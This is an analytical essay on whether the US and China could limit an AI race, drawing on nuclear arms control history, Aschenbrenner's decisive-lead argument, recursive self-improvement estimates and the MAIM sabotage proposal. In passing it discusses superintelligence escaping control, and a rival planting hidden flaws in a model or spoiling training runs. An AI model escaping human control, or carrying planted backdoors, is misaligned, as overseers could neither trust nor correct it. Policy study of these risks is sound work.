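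New START expired on 5 February 2026 with no treaty to replace it. It was in trouble well before Trump ordered the Golden Dome missile shield in January 2025. Inspections had stopped during the pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, citing American support for Ukraine. American officials increasingly wanted any new agreement to include China. In September 2025, eight months after Trump's order, Putin offered to observe the treaty's central limits for another year. The two countries remained able to destroy each other from 2010 until the treaty expired, so mutual vulnerability was not enough to preserve it.

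### Whether to tell China

The American relationship with China shows even more clearly that a country can be vulnerable without accepting it. McNamara's 1967 missile shield was meant to keep the United States from being vulnerable to China, and no American administration since then has formally acknowledged that the country is vulnerable, though Chinese specialists have long asked for such a statement. Meanwhile, China has been building the forces that would make the United States vulnerable. The Pentagon estimated that China had more than 600 warheads in 2024 and expected it to have over 1,000 by 2030, some of them on submarines and mobile launchers that are difficult to find.

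Americans who favour a declaration argue that the United States would lose little by making one, because it could not count on escaping Chinese retaliation anyway, and that it might persuade Beijing to build fewer weapons. Glaser and the physicist Steve Fetter reached a related conclusion in 2016 in *Should the United States Reject MAD?*, arguing against efforts to limit the damage that China's nuclear forces could do. Opponents worry that Beijing would feel safer using conventional force against Taiwan, and that Japan and other allies would doubt American promises to defend them. Some would also rather withhold the statement until China might offer something in return. A few believe that the United States could still limit the damage from a Chinese attack enough to matter, which would depend on how well it could find mobile missiles and submarines.

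The United States and China have no treaty limiting their nuclear forces. The standard account would predict this, because the two states have never agreed on vulnerability, but a simpler explanation is that China has refused to negotiate limits while its arsenal is so much smaller than the American one. A US declaration accepting mutual vulnerability would not change that gap. It might remove one obstacle to talks, but it is unlikely to be enough to produce a treaty.

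### What an AI equivalent would have to supply

Nuclear history gives little support to the idea that rivals must first accept vulnerability as a policy. Laird never accepted it, Nixon privately doubted it, and Kosygin called it misanthropy, yet they all helped produce a treaty that lasted thirty years. The treaty might have lasted longer if they had accepted vulnerability. Officials insisted on the withdrawal clause because they had not accepted it, and their successors used the clause in 2001.

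The fact of mutual vulnerability is not enough to produce arms control either. It existed before 1972, when there were no limits on strategic forces, and it remained after New START expired. Nor does every arms agreement need it. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which Maurer discusses, gave the United States a ten-to-six advantage over Japan in battleships in exchange for an American promise not to fortify bases in the western Pacific. No fleet of that time could destroy a country within hours, but each government thought it had gained something worth having. Japan later cheated on its commitments, and the treaty did not prevent war.

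Limits on missile defence were politically possible between 1969 and 1972 because enough people in Washington believed that a nationwide defence would not give the United States a usable advantage within the next several years, either because the Soviets would offset it or because Congress would not pay for it. People could believe this without giving up the pursuit of advantage for good. The belief was also fairly easy to hold because it was largely true, as SDI's later failure to produce a working shield confirmed. The Soviets were ready to accept equal limits too, for reasons that remain unclear.

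For AI to have an equivalent, Washington and Beijing would therefore have to hold a similar belief at the same time, namely that their rival could offset or punish any lead they gained by racing ahead during the life of an agreement. The belief would also need to be roughly true, or one side's success would destroy it. Such a belief looks harder to sustain for AI than for missile defence. Laird could accept a treaty because the system he wanted was years away and the Senate had nearly refused to fund even its first phase. A government that expects a decisive lead in AI within two or three years, and already has the money to pursue it, could follow Laird's reasoning and decide not to sign.

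## The view that a decisive lead in AI leaves no basis for limits

Some writers on AI think the first country to build superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, will gain a decisive strategic advantage, perhaps within a few years. With a lead that large, it could impose its will on every rival, including those with nuclear weapons. Limits would then appeal only to the country that is behind.

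### Aschenbrenner's case

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known version of the argument in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He begins with the 1991 Gulf War, in which Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but an American-led coalition with technology 20 to 30 years ahead won the ground war in 100 hours. The coalition lost 31 tanks and Iraq lost more than 3,000. Aschenbrenner expects billions of automated scientists and engineers to produce a century of military progress in less than a decade. At that pace, a lead of one to three years could give as large a military advantage as the coalition had.

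He thinks the advantage would extend to nuclear weapons. Better sensors might find the quietest submarines, tiny drones might sabotage missiles before launch, and robot factories might build thousands of interceptors for each remaining missile. He claims that a lead of a couple of years would mean complete dominance. He is more cautious about his more famous claim that a lead of "mere months" could be decisive, which he calls plausible, and only if AI progress becomes explosively fast. He also admits that nobody knows the limits of science or how much friction would slow things down.

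Aschenbrenner considers an international safety treaty "fanciful". He argues that governments that took AI seriously enough to fear it would also see that a lag of a few months could be permanent. Each would be tempted to break out of the treaty and would expect the others to do the same. In a footnote he contrasts this with the arms control of the 1980s, which left both superpowers with thousands of warheads, so neither could have overwhelmed the other by secretly building more. He argues that a crash programme can upset the balance when weapons are few or technology is changing quickly, and cites the Washington Naval Treaty as a case where limits made matters worse.

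This contrast depends on how much cheating each side could survive and does not require anyone to have accepted vulnerability as a policy. It therefore fits the history of the ABM Treaty better than the usual comparison does. A Soviet violation of that treaty would have taken years to matter.

Aschenbrenner does expect limits eventually. Once it is clear that the United States will win, he wants it to offer China a guarantee of non-interference and a share of the peaceful benefits in return for rules on safety and proliferation. He also wants the lead for safety, since a country two years ahead, unlike one two months ahead, could stop for six months to check its systems. But on his account the United States could destroy China's armed forces without significant losses, so it is hard to see what would make it keep its guarantee.

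### How a small lead is supposed to grow

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls this family of views the "dominance doctrine". The paper compiles the doctrine from published statements and does not endorse it. Its adherents include people who run AI companies. The paper quotes a pitch deck in which Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, predicted that companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch. Anthropic had a financial incentive to say this because it was raising money.

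The idea of a decisive lead predates the AI companies. In *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, the blogger pimpale traces it to Eliezer Yudkowsky's warnings, beginning in 2001, that a self-improving AI might take off within days or hours, and to a 2005 article by the philosopher Nick Bostrom about a permanent world government enabled by AI.

The doctrine starts with AI that can do most or all of the work of AI research. Progress is then no longer limited by the speed of human researchers, and each generation of AI builds a better one sooner. If chips or electricity run short, AI may help design better chips. The first country to reach this stage widens its lead over the others, and *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, adds that it could use that lead to interfere with their AI projects. The leading country then applies its AI to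 weapons, cyber attack and industry until it can neutralise its rivals with little loss to itself. It can then shut down every other AI programme by force or threat, which makes its position permanent.

Amadori and colleagues describe the growth as exponential and the gap as certain to widen, but steady exponential growth alone does not make a rival fall further behind in relative terms. Suppose two countries follow the same path six months apart, and AI capability on some scale doubles every twelve months. The leader is always about 1.4 times as capable as the follower. Now suppose that each doubling takes half as long as the one before, starting with twelve months.

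| Month | Leader's capability | Follower's capability | Leader's multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 18 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 21 | 8 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| 22.5 | 16 | 3.4 | 4.8 |

The follower is still only six months behind, but six months now covers much more progress. These numbers are invented and extreme, since they would reach infinity in month 24, but they illustrate the acceleration the doctrine depends on. For a lead of months to become decisive, AI progress has to speed up as AI improves, and keep speeding up until the leader passes whatever level of capability wins wars.

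The view also depends on two less obvious assumptions. The first is that the follower cannot copy the leader, although Aschenbrenner himself thought in 2024 that China could easily steal American algorithms or finished models, which is why he wanted American laboratories locked down. The second is that the leader can control what it builds. Amadori and colleagues identify this as the main difference between the dominance doctrine and the view that superintelligence would escape everyone's control. They also doubt that the winning state would be stable, because a small group in command of a superintelligence could seize power at home.

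### Why a leader might refuse even to give warning

In *Proving the Negative* (2026), Mark Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, writes that some nuclear agreements rested partly on accepting parity and mutual vulnerability, and that a race for a lasting monopoly in AI "may offer no comparable basis for restraint". Most of the article is about verification, and he argues this point briefly and with several qualifications.

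He tests it on a modest agreement. The United States and China would declare in advance any AI training run that used more than a set amount of computing and let the other side monitor it, but neither would have to stop. Daley thinks both might want this if they expected development to continue, if neither expected a small, temporary lead to become a lasting monopoly, and if the cost of an emergency effort to catch up outweighed the benefits of secrecy. If a large lead is decisive, however, the follower would welcome the agreement, but the leader would have no reason to join, because warning helps the follower respond in time and reduces the leader's potential gain.

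Several of the officials who produced the ABM Treaty never accepted vulnerability, which weakens the first half of Daley's comparison. The second half does not depend on that acceptance. His condition that neither side expects a temporary lead to last is close to the belief that made limits possible between 1969 and 1972.

Daley also explains why compliance would be hard to check. To confirm that a training run stayed below a threshold, inspectors might need to know how many chips a data centre holds, how they are connected and what they are computing. Inspectors could then also learn how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power and how a leading laboratory works. A government that fears this will withhold data, which leaves its rival less certain. Domestic opponents of the agreement will use the uncertainty to demand closer inspection, which increases the fear of spying.

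Politics decides how much uncertainty is acceptable. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Both governments chose their numbers for political rather than seismological reasons. The treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests, which were the kind that needed inspection. Daley's cycle would presumably be worse if a lead in AI were decisive, because the secrets would be worth more and a single undetected violation could determine the outcome. Detecting a prohibited training run would be too late if the other side had already trained and copied the model.

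### A simple model of racing and restraint

The incentives in this argument can be put into numbers. The model that follows is purely illustrative and comes from none of these writers. Let mutual restraint be worth 0 to each side. Racing gives a country a chance *w* of winning, which is worth *V*, and otherwise it loses, which costs *L*. The expected value of racing is

*wV* − (1 − *w*)*L*.

If *V* and *L* are both 100, a leader with a 70 per cent chance of winning expects 70 − 30, or +40. A follower with a 30 per cent chance expects 30 − 70, or −40. Only the follower wants limits, and because the two values add up to zero, it cannot offer the leader a concession that leaves both better off than racing.

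In the nuclear case, retaliation changes the value of winning. Suppose "winning" means striking first and destroying most of the opponent's weapons, but the surviving weapons are certain to inflict a net loss of 100 in return. *V* is then −100. The leader and the follower both expect −100 whatever their chances of winning, so both prefer restraint, although neither has become less ambitious.

| | Leader (*w* = 0.7) | Follower (*w* = 0.3) |
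|---|---|---|
| Winning worth 100, losing costs 100 | +40 | −40 |
| Certain retaliation: winning worth −100, losing costs 100 | −100 | −100 |
| Losing much worse: winning worth 100, losing costs 300 | −20 | −180 |

Retaliation does not have to be certain to make racing a bad choice. If the leader's payoff is 100 when it escapes retaliation and −100 when it does not, racing stops being worthwhile once the chance of retaliation passes about 29 per cent. A leader in AI would therefore need considerable confidence that it could disarm a nuclear rival. Whether AI could provide that confidence depends on submarines, mobile missiles and defences.

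The model leaves out prizes short of conquest, but the superpowers kept competing for them. AI also offers such prizes, including economic growth, so retaliation would not remove every reason to race.

The third row of the table weakens the case for the dominance doctrine. Its adherents describe losing as a catastrophe, and Aschenbrenner writes that if America and its allies fail to win "we risk it all". If losing is three times as bad as winning is good, a leader with a 70 per cent chance of winning should prefer restraint. The leader races only if its chance of winning, *w*, is greater than *L*/(*V* + *L*), which rises from 50 per cent when the stakes are equal to 75 per cent when losing is three times as bad.

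Aschenbrenner would reply that restraint is worth less than 0, because the other side may cheat. If losing is worth −300, a 10 per cent chance that a rival secretly breaks out of the agreement and wins makes the agreement worth −30 to the leader, which is worse than racing at −20. The leader would sign only if it could hold the risk below about 7 per cent. The follower, which expects −180 from racing, would accept any risk below 60 per cent. The follower should therefore be keener on limits and willing to accept weaker verification.

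The model also allows unequal bargains when the loss from losing is slightly larger than the gain from winning. With *L* at 120, the leader expects +34 from racing and the follower −54. If the follower made a concession that both sides valued at between 34 and 54, both would do better than by racing. The concession might be accepting a treaty that preserves the leader's advantage, as the Washington Naval Treaty did for the United States. But a lead in AI may be harder to freeze than a ratio of battleships.

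### Whether AI research already feeds on itself

The doctrine's first link can be measured, and AI companies began publishing relevant figures in 2026. On 17 September Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. The figure comes from Anthropic's prototype R&D Automation Index, which uses a scale devised by the research organisation Epoch AI. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without people. At AL4, the "leads" level, AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic found that more than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above, which includes close collaboration with people, and that none was at AL5.

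A rise from under 1 to 26 per cent in six months is very fast. But Anthropic based the index on its own records, such as Slack messages, and the index measures who does the work, not how fast it goes. If the 26 per cent were a share of working time, and AI made those tasks instantaneous and nothing else changed, research would go only about 35 per cent faster. The true effect could be larger, because AI also speeds up the tasks it shares with people, or smaller, if people have to check everything AI produces. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of code has already become the bottleneck at Anthropic.

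In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) make the best available attempt to judge acceleration from such figures. They show that AI might not cause an intelligence explosion even if it could do all the research, because new ideas may become harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them. The statistician I. J. Good had written in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" cause one. Cunningham and colleagues ask instead whether AI progress could accelerate with no increase in outside inputs such as researchers and chips. They call this self-sustaining acceleration, and it is the kind of growth that would widen a six-month lead.

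In their model, better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI helps to find better algorithms. The loop accelerates if the product of three quantities is greater than one:

- the algorithmic progress that comes from more research effort
- the research effort that comes from more capable AI
- the gain in capability that comes from better algorithms

They estimate the first at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They estimate the third at about 6.5, measuring capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. The second must therefore be greater than 1 divided by 6.5, or about 0.15, which means that each extra point on the index must raise research productivity by more than about 15 per cent.

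The actual figure is probably lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers. In the documentation for Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point, and reaching the threshold would have required a roughly tenfold gain. Cunningham and colleagues think even fourfold is very likely an overestimate. In a survey by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. A doubling over the same 16 points would be only about 4 per cent a point.

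The threshold is less certain than the comparison suggests. It is based on algorithms becoming three times as efficient each year, but Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate of ten times for the full range of improvements. Using that number in their formula, with the others unchanged, lowers the threshold to about 7 per cent, which the 9 per cent estimate would exceed. Other evidence could raise the threshold. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing devoted to running AI for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. If research inputs are now growing much faster than before, each unit of input is producing less progress, and the threshold is higher.

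The 9 per cent is also an average over a period in which the gains were probably rising. The authors conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain itself but is getting stronger, and they do not rule out acceleration in the near future. The calculation also leaves out the revenue that better AI brings in, which buys more chips. On this evidence, a government should treat a runaway lead as a serious possibility that has not been established.

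Forecasts also differ widely. In August 2025 METR asked experts and superforecasters whether growth in effective computing, which combines hardware and better algorithms, would triple in speed by 2029. The median expert put the chance at 20 per cent and the median superforecaster at 8 per cent. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60 per cent chance that an AI system could build its own successor without help by the end of 2028. The two questions are different, and Cunningham and colleagues' reasoning implies that Clark could be right even if no explosion followed.

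Several shortages could stop an acceleration after it begins. Experiments need chips, and some algorithmic gains appear only when developers train larger models, so better algorithms may be of little use without more computing. AI may also improve only some parts of the process. Software that already runs at half its theoretical efficiency can at most become twice as efficient. The result would be what Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt, which ends when the neglected parts limit overall progress. In the six-month example, a leader whose spurt ended at month 18 would be twice as capable as its rival, and the rival would reach the same level six months later.

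Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish narrow from broad capabilities. AI improves fastest where a computer can check the answer, as in programming and mathematics. Acceleration confined to such tasks would improve AI research and probably hacking. It would do less for submarine-hunting sensors, drone factories or missile interceptors, which have to be built and tested in the physical world. The cyber capabilities in the dominance doctrine could therefore arrive well before the others. If acceleration were broad, however, Cunningham and colleagues expect that small differences in skill between companies or states could become large differences in power.

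### When belief is enough to block an agreement

Governments have to decide before these measurements are settled, so *w* and *V* in the racing model are beliefs. Suppose both countries think they have a 60 per cent chance of winning. With equal stakes, each expects +20 from racing and neither wants limits. At least one of them is mistaken, since the chances cannot add up to 120 per cent. Both governments would also refuse to sign if they wrongly believed that AI would give someone a decisive advantage. American officials likewise developed MIRVs partly to overcome a nationwide Soviet defence that never existed.

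*Situational Awareness* drew this criticism soon after it appeared. *Against Aschenbrenner*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that Aschenbrenner's account helps to create the dangerous race it claims to describe, by presenting AI as a matter of national security. Abiri (2025), a law professor at Peking University, sees the same belief in policy. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, he argues that governments and companies use the hope of a durable lead to justify removing safety rules, and that this hope reduces international coordination to declarations without force. He thinks the hope is mistaken because rivals catch up within months, but his argument about its political effects would hold even if a lead could last.

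Neither work shows that the belief alone drives policy. Governments would probably compete over a technology as valuable as AI even if nobody had written about decisive leads, and commercial rivalry would continue too. The criticism also doesn't refute Aschenbrenner, since a prediction can encourage a race and still be correct about what the winner would gain.

Not everyone who shares his expectation of rapid progress draws his conclusion. The Next Web reports that Anthropic, a leader in the field, called in June 2026 for a verifiable global way to slow or pause the most advanced AI development. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's Sam Altman urged a slower pace in September, though they disagreed about how to achieve it. The simple model, which predicts that leaders will resist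 limits, misses these cases because it assumes that the winner keeps control of its AI. Amodei and Altman do not take that for granted. Companies are also not states, and President Trump rejected Amodei's call.

Anthropic has also volunteered some of the warning that Daley expects a leader to withhold. It plans to publish its automation index regularly, which will show the Chinese government roughly how much of the company's research is done by AI. The index contains no algorithms or notice of training runs, so it discloses much less than Daley's proposed agreement would. It could even make an agreement harder to reach, because a government that sees its rival's figure rise from under 1 to 26 per cent in six months may conclude that it has nearly lost the race.

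Instead of racing or bargaining, such a government could try to disable its rival's data centres. Aschenbrenner warns in a footnote that everyone will have a strong incentive to do this to an enemy's superintelligence data centres before the enemy's lead becomes irreversible. The follower might then avoid its −40 by acting, and the leader's +40 depends on whether its data centres survive.

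## The view that rivals can hold each other's AI projects at risk

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, is a proposal to use the temptation to attack a rival's data centres as a deterrent. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) introduced it in their March paper, *Superintelligence Strategy*. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang founded Scale AI, which supplies training data. They expect rivals to sabotage any state's aggressive bid for dominance through AI before it succeeds, so a government that foresees this should decide not to try.

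The name echoes MAD on purpose. If the resemblance is close enough, AI does have a counterpart to the vulnerability of 1972.

### Motive and means

Hendrycks and his co-authors share the dominance doctrine's fear of a decisive lead, but they conclude that rivals have a reason to stop the leader's project while they still can. Those rivals face subjugation if the leader keeps control of its superintelligence, and they face an uncontrolled superintelligence, along with everyone else, if the leader loses control. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a September 2025 reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja add that promises would not help. Russia, for example, would take little comfort from an American assurance that the United States would use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes.

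They most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", meaning fully autonomous AI research and development. This corresponds to AL5, the top level of the scale behind Anthropic's automation index. Hendrycks and Khoja think a recursion could turn a lead of a few months into an unbeatable one. It would also make a loss of control more likely, because people would oversee very little of the work.

Rivals also have the means to interfere. The most advanced AI projects need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in buildings so large and hot that developers cannot easily put them underground. Security at most AI companies is lax, and the supply chains for the best chips are fragile. Fixing these weaknesses would take time and money that companies would rather spend on the race. Hendrycks and colleagues infer from rivals' motive and means that MAIM is already the default, whether or not anyone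 adopts it as a policy.

Governments have not behaved much as MAIM predicts so far. In *Refining MAIM* (MIRI, 2025), David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute asks why nobody has yet observed threats or sabotage against AI projects, beyond restrictions on chip exports. In the 2026 RAND essay *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr finds that neither Washington nor Beijing seems to expect a sudden, decisive shift. American officials assume they are ahead and can stay there, while according to most reports, Chinese experts expect a gradual competition in which using AI widely matters as much as having the best model. MAIM is therefore a forecast of what governments will do once they become frightened, and it may still be correct, since a state has no reason to sabotage a project it does not fear.

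### From espionage to open attack

The proposal includes an escalation ladder of increasingly severe actions. Governments would start with espionage and move on to covert sabotage that spoils training runs, then to open cyberattacks, then to physical attacks on data centres or their power supply. After that, they would threaten targets that have nothing to do with AI. An attacker that starts with milder actions gives the other government a chance to back down and shows that worse may follow. MIRI notes a more practical reason to escalate gradually, since the attacker will not know which methods work until it tries them.

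Hendrycks and his co-authors think the ladder would need further measures to be safe. They want governments to discuss in advance which kinds of project they would not tolerate, and to learn to tell these from data centres that only run consumer services. They want companies to build data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people. They also propose inspections, partly carried out by AI, and jointly controlled off-switches. Hendrycks and Khoja hope the standoff would last some years, until states could replace it with something easier to verify.

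Under MAIM, states would also agree not to harden their AI projects against sabotage. Hendrycks and his co-authors compare this to the ABM Treaty of 1972, which limited missile defences. In both cases, each side would leave something valuable exposed because protecting it could look like preparing for an attack.

### Where the comparison with MAD breaks down

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that MAIM differs in structure from MAD, since it depends on pre-emption rather than retaliation. They liken this pre-emption to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They say they compared MAIM to MAD to help readers understand it, and that the argument for MAIM rests on the features of AI. This is a fair answer to critics who reject MAIM merely because it is unlike MAD, but it does not settle whether MAIM would calm a crisis. In most of the respects compared, MAIM would make waiting harder than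 MAD does.

| | Mutual assured destruction | MAIM | What the difference favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the deterred state stands to lose | Its society | An AI project | Racing, unless sabotage could lead to war |
| When the other state acts | After a nuclear attack | Before the project succeeds | Early attack |
| What triggers action | A nuclear strike | A judgement about what a project is for | Early attack, if the stakes are high |
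| Whether the trigger is visible | Usually, within minutes | Buildings are visible, but their computations are not | Early attack, or none when one is due |
| How long the damage lasts | Generations | Perhaps weeks, perhaps years | Repeated attacks |
| Whether protection is possible | Hardly, against a large attack | Possibly, given time | Attack before the protection is ready |

The most important difference between MAD and MAIM is timing. A government that is unsure whether it faces an attack can wait under MAD, because its submarines will still be able to retaliate later, but a government that waits under MAIM may lose its chance to stop a rival's project. Mazarr points out that a state that reached superintelligence before anyone attacked it could then prevent the attack. The waiting government is therefore in much the same position as country B in the missile example.

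Critics of MAIM tend to miss that attacking first does little to protect a country's own data centres, which favours restraint. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (Arnold, 2025) describes a spiral in which each government reasons that its rival is about to attack, that it will lose if the rival does, and that it must therefore attack first. This reasoning works for nuclear weapons because a first strike can destroy the weapons the opponent would have used. But an attack on data centres leaves the victim's missiles and most of its hackers untouched, so the victim can sabotage the attacker's project in return, unless the AI running in the victim's data centres is also its main weapon. Each state therefore has much less reason to strike merely because the other might, although it still has a strong reason to strike before the other finishes its AI project.

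This protection is weakest against states with little AI of their own. IAPS's Oscar Delaney observes that Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage American projects, because Russia cannot otherwise compete. Hendrycks and Khoja think such a state might resort to preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' best models. The United States could not deter Russia by threatening Russian data centres, because they hardly matter. It would have to threaten something else, as in ordinary military deterrence.

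### Whether anyone could recognise the moment to act

Arnold, a political scientist at Virginia Commonwealth University, supports the aim of MAIM but doubts that states could observe each other well enough. Intelligence agencies can count chips and data centres, but better algorithms can produce large gains without more of either. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that had cost much less to develop than its American counterparts, and senior American officials said they were surprised. Progress may also come in bursts too quick for spies to report, or in many laboratories at once.

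Espionage creates its own problems. A spy who learns how close a rival is to superintelligence may also learn how to build it, so the rival cannot easily tell monitoring from theft. A government that fears sabotage also has a strong incentive to spread false reports that its programme is struggling.

Because of these difficulties, a government might attack a harmless project, such as a national cloud-computing service for which China had been stockpiling chips, or miss a real bid for dominance. Arnold considers missing a real bid potentially existential, and a simple calculation shows how fear of that error would encourage attacks on harmless projects.

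Suppose a government thinks that failing to stop a real bid for dominance would do it 300 units of harm, on the same invented scale as before. An attack would certainly stop the project but would bring 30 units of harm through retaliation and the risk of war. If *p* is the probability that the bid is real, the expected harm from waiting is 300*p*, so attacking looks better once *p* passes 10 per cent. Even if the government's estimates were perfectly accurate, nine out of ten attacks launched at that threshold would hit projects that posed no such danger. If an attack brought 150 units of harm instead, the government would wait until *p* reached 50 per cent. An anxious government therefore waits mainly because it fears escalation, and a ladder of low-risk, deniable first steps partly removes that fear, though mistakes on the lowest steps do less harm.

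Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without their proposals. They are right that governments would feel these pressures without MAIM. But a government that has publicly threatened to sabotage a particular kind of project will also find it harder to hold back when it believes it has found one.

A related problem is choosing a red line, the point at which a rival will act. Wildeford and Delaney argue in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that nothing in AI development is as unmistakable as a nuclear strike. A leader could advance in small steps, none of which seems to justify a war. Anthropic's index, for example, rose steeply in 2026, but a foreign government could not have pointed to a particular day when the company crossed a line.

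Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a red line can be vague and still deter. American generals have indicated that they might respond with nuclear weapons to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack, without saying exactly how destructive it would have to be. No rival has tested that threshold by taking down the American power grid. Delaney adds the example that Russia is more cautious about flying aircraft near NATO territory than it would be if nobody ever shot at them.

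The cyberattack example also counts against MAIM. Wildeford and Delaney cite the same American policy, from the 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, to argue that China could risk nuclear war by sabotaging an American AI project. Vague threats can deter sabotage as well as racing. An attack on a power grid is also a single, hostile act, whereas governments don't currently treat a company's ongoing improvements to its software as aggression.

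Whether rivals could respond in time depends on how quickly fully automated AI research would lead to superintelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections put this at months to years, which would be long enough to respond. Abecassis thinks it could happen too fast for that, and that the start of automated research is in any case the last possible moment to react. He also argues that the original proposal is circular, because states are supposed to gain inspections by threatening sabotage but need the inspections to know when to carry out the threat.

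The circularity is only partial, because spies and satellites provide some information before inspections begin. Hendrycks and Khoja expect deterrence to rely on these sources at first and to add inspections later. The earliest period would then be the worst, because governments would be relying on threats based on their poorest information.

### Whether the threat of sabotage would deter

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) raised a more basic objection in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary published within days of the proposal. A state that gives up its bid for superintelligence loses the project, and so does a state that carries on and is sabotaged. If the two outcomes are equally bad, the state may as well carry on and hope to escape sabotage.

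The racing model from the previous section can show how far this objection goes. In its equal-stakes case, the leader expects +40 from racing and 0 from restraint. Let *s* be the chance that sabotage stops its project, and *K* the extra cost of being stopped, beyond losing the project. Racing is now worth

(1 − *s*) × 40 − *sK*.

| Extra cost of being stopped (*K*) | Chance of successful sabotage needed to deter the leader |
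|---|---|
| 0 | The leader is never worse off for trying |
| 10, for wasted investment | 80% |
| 40, for serious retaliation | 50% |
| 100, for a wider war | about 29% |

In the first row, which represents the commentary's objection, even perfectly reliable sabotage cannot make racing worse than restraint. In the other rows, sabotage deters the leader if it is very likely to work or likely to lead to something much worse. Abecassis reaches a similar conclusion using the standard distinction between deterrence by denial, which means convincing a state that an action will fail, and deterrence by punishment, which means convincing it that the action will hurt even if it succeeds. He argues that sabotage probably cannot prevent an AI project from succeeding, so MAIM would have to depend on punishment, which carries a greater risk of war.

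Abecassis's evidence on denial is suggestive but thin. Developers watch training runs closely and can return to an earlier saved version if something goes wrong. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged centrifuges in Iran's uranium enrichment programme, probably affected only 11 per cent of the machines it could have hit. In the war games Abecassis has attended, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's AI projects, but this only slowed progress and never stopped it. He admits that the sample is small. Players in a war game also know only as much about real cyber weapons as its designers do.

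Sabotage might do more harm by undermining confidence in a model than by destroying machines. Delaney suggests that China could plant hidden flaws in an American model, or merely claim to have done so, and the United States might then hesitate to trust the model with military work. A state does not gain a decisive advantage from a superintelligence it is afraid to use, though a government under pressure might use the model anyway.

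The effects of physical attacks would last longer, but the attacks would be far more dangerous. Mazarr argues that neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Delaney notes that China does not seem able to launch its longest-range missiles in a way that the United States would recognize as non-nuclear. American commanders might mistake such an attack for the start of a nuclear war. Iran is a poor precedent because it had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

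Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even if it does not stop a determined rival. The rival would have to spend money on protection instead of research. If the riskiest methods, such as a recursion, triggered sabotage, the rival might choose safer ones. And a state that hardened its projects and refused to talk would reveal its intentions, and others "could then justifiably consider sober next steps". The first two benefits are real and do not depend on perfect sabotage. The third is more doubtful, since a state that was merely afraid of attack would also harden its data centres.

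Delaney gives a rough probability for each step of the argument. He gives a 70 per cent chance that China will expect an American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless. If so, he gives a 60 per cent chance that China will delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage, and if that happens, a 60 per cent chance that the United States will back down. The chance of all three is about 25 per cent. The same numbers imply a chance of about 17 per cent, which Delaney does not calculate, that China sabotages American AI and the United States does not back down. These are one researcher's guesses, but anyone who thinks MAIM is likely to work should also estimate how often it would go wrong.

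### Whether any stable equilibrium exists

Some critics argue that mutual restraint under MAIM is not an equilibrium, meaning that each side could do better by abandoning it. They reason that a rational state would always race, because the rewards of superintelligence might be almost unlimited while sabotage only imposes a delay. But this argument would rule out all deterrence, not just MAIM, because if the prize were unlimited, even a tiny chance of winning it would justify any finite loss. The leader in the table above can be deterred because its prize is large but limited.

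A less extreme version appears in RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, which starts with a one-round prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. Each country does better by sabotaging the other, whatever the other does, so mutual sabotage is the equilibrium. Both would be better off cooperating, which would produce the most economic growth. The paper then adds powerful new weapons, repeated rounds and pre-emptive strikes to the game.

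Repetition can change the result. Suppose, for illustration, that both countries gain 3 in each round if neither sabotages the other, and 1 if both do. A country that sabotages a peaceful rival gains 5 that round, but the rival sabotages it in every later round. The first country therefore gains 2 more now but loses 2 in each later round. Peace can last if the chance of another round is at least one-half.

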